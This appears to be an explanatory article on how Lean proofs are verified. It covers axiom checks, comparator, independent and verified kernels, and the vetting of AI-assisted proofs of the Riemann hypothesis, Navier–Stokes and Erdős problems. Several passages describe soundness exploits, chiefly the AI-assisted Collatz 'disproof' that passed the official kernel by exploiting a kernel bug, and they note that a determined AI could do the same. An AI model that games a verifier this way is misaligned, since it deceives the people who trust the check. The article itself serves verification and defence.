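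It is more reliable to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas:

```
axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := bad
#print axioms two_and_two
```

Lean's output shows that `two_and_two` depends on `bad`. If a proof or one of its lemmas has a gap marked by `sorry`, the list of axioms includes `sorryAx`, which Lean puts in place of every `sorry`.

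Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction merges them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and Lean uses it to derive that every proposition is either true or false. Any other axiom that a proof depends on needs an explanation.

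One common extra entry in the axiom list means that the proof relies on compiled code, as proofs by `native_decide` do. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, uses this tactic to "prove" the theorem in a very short file. It exploits a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a part at an astronomically distant position, the function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list showed the extra entry. Lean's developers have since fixed the function. External checkers cannot check proofs that rely on compiled code, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

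The axiom list can also change between Lean versions even when the file has not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The newer version uses a different library proof of a small fact that the theorem needs. The change is harmless, but anyone who publishes an axiom list should give the Lean version with it.

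The axiom list has two weaknesses. Lean prints it in a session that also runs the author's code, which could alter the output. The list also shows what a proof depends on, but not whether the kernel checked the proof. It was empty for the file that turned off the kernel.

### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

The three files that pass every check in the table contain valid proofs, but their theorems do not mean what a casual reader would think. One uses a number system with one element, where 2 + 2 and 5 are both 0. Another redefines the plus sign so that a + b is the usual sum plus one. The third defines "prime" without requiring a prime to be at least 2.

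A person can find all of this by reading the statement and its definitions. The tool comparator automates the tedious part of the job, which is making sure that the theorem somebody proved is the one somebody else asked for. Before looking at the proof, a person writes a challenge file that contains the formal statement with `sorry` as its proof, and lists the axioms that a solution may use. The person claiming a proof supplies a solution file. As Lean's *Comparator* describes, the program then

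1. builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as data;
2. does the same with the solution;
3. compares the two versions of the statement, along with every definition that they use, including definitions inside definitions;
4. checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms;
5. replays the solution in Lean's kernel.

If the challenge uses the ordinary plus sign, a statement that uses an altered one fails at the third step, even though the two statements look identical on screen.

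The result still depends on the challenge file being correct. If that file uses the faulty definition of "prime", comparator will report that the two files agree. The check also requires that nobody has compiled the solution beforehand on the same machine, since a malicious solution could have changed the challenge. Finally, it relies on the sandbox being secure, so the instructions include an extra command that guards against a known hole that a coming version of Linux will close.

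Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as "true" or "false" for an open conjecture. A solver can instead fill in the conjecture itself, which is like answering x² = 4 with "the set of all x with x² = 4". Comparator accepts this, so a person has to read the answer.

A challenge has fidelity if it expresses the intended theorem, and fidelity errors are common. The website Artificial Wasteland rechecked the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove.

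### Replaying the proof in other checkers

A build produces compiled files that contain the proof terms. The program `leanchecker` (formerly `lean4checker`) reads these files and passes every declaration to the kernel again. This catches Sonny's last file, which uses a debugging option to store a theorem that the kernel has never checked. It also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. It does not flag a new axiom or `sorry`, because the kernel treats both as legitimate assumptions.

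An attacker could also tamper with the compiled files, which `leanchecker` reads without validating their format. Exporting the proof avoids this problem. `lean4export` writes the definitions and proofs in the kernel's own language, and a checker that shares no code with Lean can read the result. According to *Export format*, nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker examines the contents of the exported file and shows the reader the theorem.

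Besides nanoda, the best-known external checker is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. External checkers protect against mistakes in the official kernel, since a false proof has to pass both programs. Rechecking all of Mathlib takes nanoda about 16 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for the official kernel.

Lean's Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Nine of them wrongly accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, so an independent checker is not necessarily reliable. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs. However, lean4lean rejected seven valid ones, so a rejection may be the checker's error.

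### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is almost a century old, is that repeatedly applying a certain rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which should have no proof, and reported it as issue #14576. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the incident.

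The bug was in how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean users define a data type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, a list is either empty or an entry followed by a list. A definition can also use the type it is defining inside another type, as when a tree is a node with a list of branches, each of which is a tree. For a nested definition like this, the kernel generates a copy of the list type with trees as its entries and works with the copy.

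Types can have parameters, such as the type of a list's entries, and some types have a parameter that none of their parts use. When the kernel generated its copy of a type, it dropped any unused parameter along with the expression the author had supplied for it, so it never checked that expression. Somebody could put a meaningless expression there and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which everything follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

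This could not happen in ordinary use, because the part of Lean that processes people's code checks the expression before the kernel receives the definition. In the false disproof, a program sent the definition straight to the kernel, skipping that check.

nanoda did check the expression, but the version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug. Some expressions extract one component from a structured object, and they name the type of the object. The old nanoda did not verify that name. The expression in the false disproof was one that the official kernel never looked at and that the old nanoda let through. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was already fixed in the current version, which would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's hypothesis is that models had just become good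 enough to find such bugs.

Of the checks in the procedure, only a current version of nanoda would have stopped the proof. The file built without errors and contained no `sorry`, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug works even against comparator. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over that part of the official code.

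### More bugs

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. A later change, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), made the kernel reject a wider class of irregular nested definitions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. Nanoda caught all the mistakes the search found.

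On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem after a wider search for bugs. Lean's release notes describe two quite different bugs that the developers fixed that month.

The first was a logical error. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a program could extract a number from a proof, two equal proofs might yield different numbers, so the kernel has a guard to prevent this contradiction. The guard depends on whether an expression's type is a proposition. When the kernel could not simplify the type far enough to tell, it treated the type as not a proposition instead of rejecting the expression, and the guard did not operate. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. lean4lean, the checker that failed in July, probably would have rejected it.

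The other bug was in memory management. Lean's runtime, the supporting code behind every Lean program, counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter was a signed 32-bit number, so it could overflow after about two billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to make the kernel read memory it had already freed, and turn that into a proof of False. Studying the kernel's logical rules would not have revealed the problem. Lean now freezes the counter when it overflows, so the object stays in memory.

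Rocq had a similar year, with seven bugs found using Claude. Breitner mentions a short spike of such bugs in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants.

### Does the kernel do too much?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks the Collatz affair exposed a flaw in Lean's design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that every rule in a kernel could introduce a contradiction, and that Lean's kernel, which has nested data types built in, has too many rules. The kernels of Isabelle and HOL Light have only a few basic rules. Separate programs use these rules to build data types and recursive functions, proving the necessary facts as ordinary theorems. A mistake in one of these programs can make a construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that this approach is very laborious, and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs,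 though fewer than some other systems.

Paulson's other objection is to storing proofs at all. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed the programming language ML for writing proof assistants. In LCF, one such system, theorems have their own data type, and only the kernel's rules can create a value of that type. Any value of that type is therefore a theorem, and the program can discard its proof. Lean keeps the whole proof term, which uses a lot of memory, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and one such checker, nanoda, had recently missed one.

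De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's essay, defends stored proofs but rejects a proposal to restrict which programs can send definitions to the kernel. An attacker could get around any such restriction by writing compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself, in a separate process from the code that produced them, and proof terms make that separation possible.

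Paulson has a good point about the size of the kernel. The July bug was in a feature that Isabelle would have built outside its kernel, and Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel's logic. Breitner has written a tool that constructs any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves the rules for using it, which is close to what Paulson recommends.

The case against stored proofs is weaker. A current nanoda would have rejected the false disproof, and it caught every mistake that Selsam's search found, although it missed one in August. Stored proofs are also particularly useful when the author is a machine. An LCF system's guarantee covers theorems created inside one running program, so a skeptical reader has to run the author's code alongside the kernel. A Lean user can export the proof and check it on a different computer with a different program.

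### Kernels with proofs of their own

A more ambitious response is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. On July 30 Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow to be practical. A proof about the checker avoids this slowdown because it has to be done only once.

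That approach produced con-leche, a checker written in Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and a proof about it under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model assigns a set to every Lean type, and a member of that set to every expression of the type. It assigns the empty set to False. Since the empty set has no members, con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

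The guarantee assumes, among other things, that a strong version of set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) restates a known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. The paper then shows that Lean and this version of set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. No checker can remove the assumption of consistency, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

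The proof about con-leche is also a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. This is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to exploit it. The Kernel Arena includes con-leche among its valid test cases, and nanoda accepts it too.

The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program must also be correct, and the August memory bug shows that they may not be. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI model translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's runtime would probably fail in con-ron, because the Rust compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug.

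Finally, the theorem covers only what con-leche accepts, so con-leche may still fail to accept a valid proof. In the arena, it declined to judge six of the 150 valid proofs and three of the invalid ones, and judged the rest correctly. On Mathlib, it used about half as much processor time as the official kernel.

Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, added the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Carneiro has been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct. In August this proof did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug, and de Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

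`lake check` does not replace a trusted copy of the statement, so an untrusted proof still needs comparator or a careful reader. Size is also a problem, as one Lean project has more than 50 million lines, about four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura warns that the current external checkers will not be able to handle the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that recheck only the parts of a project that have changed. For now, the procedure still works on very large proofs. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, took that proof through most of these steps on the day it was announced.

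## How the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note, but no paper. The files contain about 17 million lines of uncommented code and prove about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. Somebody claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, as Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and almost all of the proofs are wrong. Nobody could have refereed Alpöge's proof by reading it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

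### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it with a model in which each whole number x above 1 has a 1/ln x chance of being prime, independently of the others. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000,000, the model predicts about 78,627 primes and there are 78,498, so the error is about 129, well below √n = 1,000.

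The usual statement concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend from the values where this sum converges to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's claim is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition amounts to this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
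    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The symbol ℂ is the type of complex numbers, and `s.re` is the real part of s. The condition with `∃` excludes the negative even numbers. Without it the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function is infinite but Lean must still assign it a value.

Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the one for ζ, but with weights that repeat in a cycle, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. They control how the primes are distributed among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … and 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

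### How Alpöge and Claude found it

In an earlier attempt, Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that the request had led to a new partial result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line where Riemann conjectured they lie. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6 to November 16.

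The method builds on an argument by Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish repeatedly at the same point, as (x − 1)³ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand.

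Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting, and Claude then went well beyond his expertise. He hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. The public account leaves out a lot about how the work was done, though Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the model was internal to Anthropic.

Outsiders have since worked out the overall shape of the argument from the code. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into three steps. The first, which contains nearly all the difficulty, puts a ceiling on sums over primes. The basic sum is

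G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis holds, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π, or 1.838. At y = 10, for example, G is 1.861. The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums, with positive weights, stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) over arbitrarily late stretches of x, for every small ε.

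The second step shows that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the combined sums swing by about x^0.6, and the positive weights would prevent the swings from canceling. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is x^0.59, which the swings would eventually exceed. The last step uses a symmetry of the zeta function, under which a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. Lean has also checked the last two steps separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption.

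### The four criteria

On Xena, eight days before the release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through them on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The first question is whether the formal statement is right. The statement was Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted long before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind it, which also used these functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. That work would probably have exposed a bad mistake in the definitions.

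As a further test, volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. If Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis had accidentally been too weak, this derivation should have failed.

The second criterion is that the code compiles. Sutherland had compiled every file without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also compiled them and got identical exports of the proof. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte. An altered copy of Mathlib could have changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` without changing the text of the theorem.

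To check the third point, that the code proves the intended statement, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem matched it when checked with Comparator and with a similar tool in con-leche. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run before giving a verdict.

The last criterion is that the proof is valid. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files when Sutherland replayed them. The independent checker nanoda accepted the exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Con-leche, which Breitner had only just finished, and its Rust counterpart con-ron also accepted it. Using several independent checkers was especially useful because, as Maier reports, parts of the code skip the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false Collatz disproof had also skipped these checks in July.

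The certificate came slightly before the last checks had finished. The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, the kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of November 22, and the last stage of comparator was also still running. The gap was small, since the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other checkers had accepted the export.

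Aaronson bet on the day of the release that the proof would stand, even though a determined AI could probably exploit a kernel bug. He noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. (The Collatz disproof, which lasted three days, makes that record a little less clean.)

### Beyond the Riemann hypothesis itself

The joint certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence for the release's four other theorems, which state the generalized version, comes from other checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate run on University of Waterloo servers that covered all five theorems. Every file compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every file on replay, and nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Sutherland's comparison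 with con-leche also confirmed all five statements.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a model from the company that produced the proof also helped to test it. The kernels determined whether the proof passed, which matters because relying on Claude's opinion would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein has published the scripts so that others can repeat the run.

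The wording of the generalized theorems needs more careful checking because it comes from the release, not from Mathlib. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* puts it in words: for every Dirichlet character (the technical name for a suitable cycle of weights), every zero of its L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each clause excludes and finds that "strictly" is essential in two of the statements. If the weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), whose first factor is zero at about s = 9.06i. If the weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, repeated, the L-function is zero at s = 0. Both zeros have real part 0, so a version that allowed real part 0 would be false.

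The released statements match what mathematicians usually mean by the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. They also use the name for claims about much broader families of L-functions, which the release does not cover. Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

### A much shorter proof

On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and a more readable edition has 300,000.

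Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 files compiled, and the theorem statements were identical to the originals. Comparator ran the proof through six kernels, including both versions of Lean's own, and all six accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The shorter proof therefore passed the full procedure, including the kind of run that had not finished for the original proof when the communities certified it.

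Alpöge had predicted that the argument would get shorter, and most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. At 50 lines to a page, the compact version would still fill about 1,500 pages with uncommented code.

### What people understand so far

No one, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof when Maier reviewed its status in late November. Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The Lean proof can be checked without trusting Alpöge, but the prose version is unpublished, so readers have only his word for its length.

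The most substantial attempt at an explanation is Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. He says which facts he takes from the Lean code, and he works through the simplest case in full.

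A reader of the guide can therefore see why the hypothesis would follow from the thirteen assumptions, but must rely on Lean for the rest. Lean's kernel checks only the code, not prose descriptions of it, so people need to check the guide separately.

The proof is already useful to people who only need the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need nothing beyond the five theorems no longer depend on a conjecture. It offers much less to someone who wants to use the method elsewhere. Tao ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day, behind a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow and a rougher one about the Navier–Stokes equations. On a first look, it seemed to him to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a wide set of links between number theory and symmetry. He expects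 mathematicians to take time to digest it, but thinks it helps that they have a human author to question.

In September, before any of these announcements, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The same concern applies to the Riemann hypothesis, since a famous problem is valuable partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years.

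The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Thomas Bloom, at the University of Manchester, was more surprised by the supposed 250,000 pages than by the claim itself.

A smaller case gives some reason to hope that the proof can be simplified. In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, one hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks mathematicians working with AI models had produced a series of simpler proofs, one only three pages long. Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the simpler proofs, usually starts by asking a model for the main idea of an AI proof and then tries to fill in the details himself. The proof of the full hypothesis uses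 far more machinery, so it may not be shortened nearly as much.

A readable proof can also be hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

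### The million-dollar prize

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but did not announce an award. It expects an arduous journey from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute acknowledged that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says the principles behind them still hold. Those principles concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The institute also sees value in evaluating a solution without hurry.

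## Judging a claim to have solved an open problem

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days of its release. Most AI-written solutions to open problems get far less attention, and hundreds of them appeared in the autumn of 2026. Five questions help to sort them:

1. What exactly does the proof establish?
2. Who or what has checked it?
3. Is the result new?
4. What did people contribute?
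5. How many problems did the model try?

Jiang and colleagues propose similar evidence for research claims, and also ask how much computing a result took and whether outsiders can get the files. A proof assistant such as Lean helps only with the first two questions, and it does not check whether a proof has already been published.

The fourth question has several possible answers. A model may find the central argument, supply one essential lemma in a proof that people lead, or write a program that searches for examples. People describe all three as AI solving a problem.

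The fifth question doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it does affect what someone with a different problem should expect. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried only those ten, its approach looks promising for the next problem, but if it tried 500, each solution cost up to $100,000 once the failures are counted.

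### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor curiosities to problems central to number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,179 by early 2026 according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Bloom marks a problem "open" when he knows of no solution, but somebody may have published one in an obscure journal or as a side remark in a paper on another topic. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years before their status changed.

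Thomas Bloom's website lists an Erdős problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a published solution, and this label has been misread. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found published papers he hadn't known about, which was a useful literature search but not a set of new solutions. By early 2026, AI had helped to move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by finding existing papers, and Scientific American counted at least two original proofs among them.

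*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Google system on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. A model discarded most of the bad answers, and experts then graded 200 answers and found 137 of them fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were correct proofs, but 50 of them proved a reading of the problem that Erdős plainly did not intend. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

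The system found solutions to five of 700 problems (0.7%) that appear to be new, though nobody can search every old paper to be sure. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, rather than because they were hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without indicating its source.

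*AI contributions to Erdős problems*, a community list that Tao hosts, separates solutions that a model produced alone, with no earlier result known, from those for which somebody later found a comparable published result. It has separate categories for joint work by people and models, literature searches, and the formalization or rewriting of known proofs. It also includes partial and incorrect answers. An entry can change category when an old paper turns up, so a count taken from the list needs a date.

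AlphaProof Nexus's nine solutions in 353 attempts are easier to interpret than most claims to have solved an open problem, because the number of attempts is public and Lean checked every proof.

### Proofs without formal code

Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. ChatGPT disproved this on May 20, 2026. Will Sawin then made the result explicit by showing that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has more than n^1.014 such pairs. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, n^1.014 is only about 25 times n, but growth at any fixed power above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

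The announcement came with statements from mathematicians who had read the proof in advance and believed it. Buzzard recalls in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he knew many of them and trusted a few. Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation if a person had written it. Mathematicians have always judged prose proofs this way. The evidence depends on who the readers are, and it is much stronger when they are specialists who put their names to it and don't work for the company.

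First Proof turns this kind of reading into a protocol. Eleven mathematicians, one of them a Fields medalist, took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* describes. The organizers had already proved all ten results, so they knew what a correct answer had to establish, and no solution was on the internet for a model to find. First Proof judges correctness, exposition and attribution separately, because a correct proof can be unreadable or take its main idea from a paper it doesn't cite.

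OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems in February 2026. OpenAI first thought six of the answers were probably right, then withdrew one after outside experts looked at it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Across all participating systems, as many as eight of the ten problems had at least a partial AI solution, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

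In the first round, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. Both are reasonable ways to get a proof, but they make it hard to tell what the model would have done alone. A second batch of ten problems in June 2026 had expert referees, and the organizers released all the logs. Seven of the results were correct as written, two needed minor fixes and one was wrong.

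First Proof's problems are easier than open problems in one way. The organizers already had a proof of each, so a solver could be sure that a proof existed and was not absurdly long. With an open problem, nobody knows whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. The difference can be small, though, since at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organizers solved them.

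Someone with a single AI-written proof can follow much of this procedure. They can find a referee who knows the area and ask separately whether the proof is correct and whether its ideas come from earlier work. The referee should also see the failed attempts, because if the model wrote eight proofs and seven had errors that took a day to spot, there is reason to doubt the eighth.

### Navier–Stokes

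The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an outside force such as gravity or stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problem is, roughly, to determine whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

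The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one settles it. Statements A and B say that breakdown never happens when there is no outside force, for a fluid filling all of space (A) or repeating periodically (B). Statements C and D say that breakdown can happen, and they allow a smooth force. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite.

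The word "smooth" carries the difficulty. Without that condition the problem would be easy. One could write down any velocity u that blows up, choose a pressure p, and define the force as whatever makes the equation true:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u.

Usually the force f blows up along with the fluid, which proves nothing interesting. In OpenAI's solution, the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

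The result therefore meets the official conditions, but it does not show that a fluid can break down without an external force, which is how many people would understand the problem. A rougher proof for the unforced equations followed in November. Tao discussed it, among other results, alongside the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to write and check a Lean version, which took 17 hours. The formal statement came almost unchanged from Formal Conjectures. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

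The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. It used about 130 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as the Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

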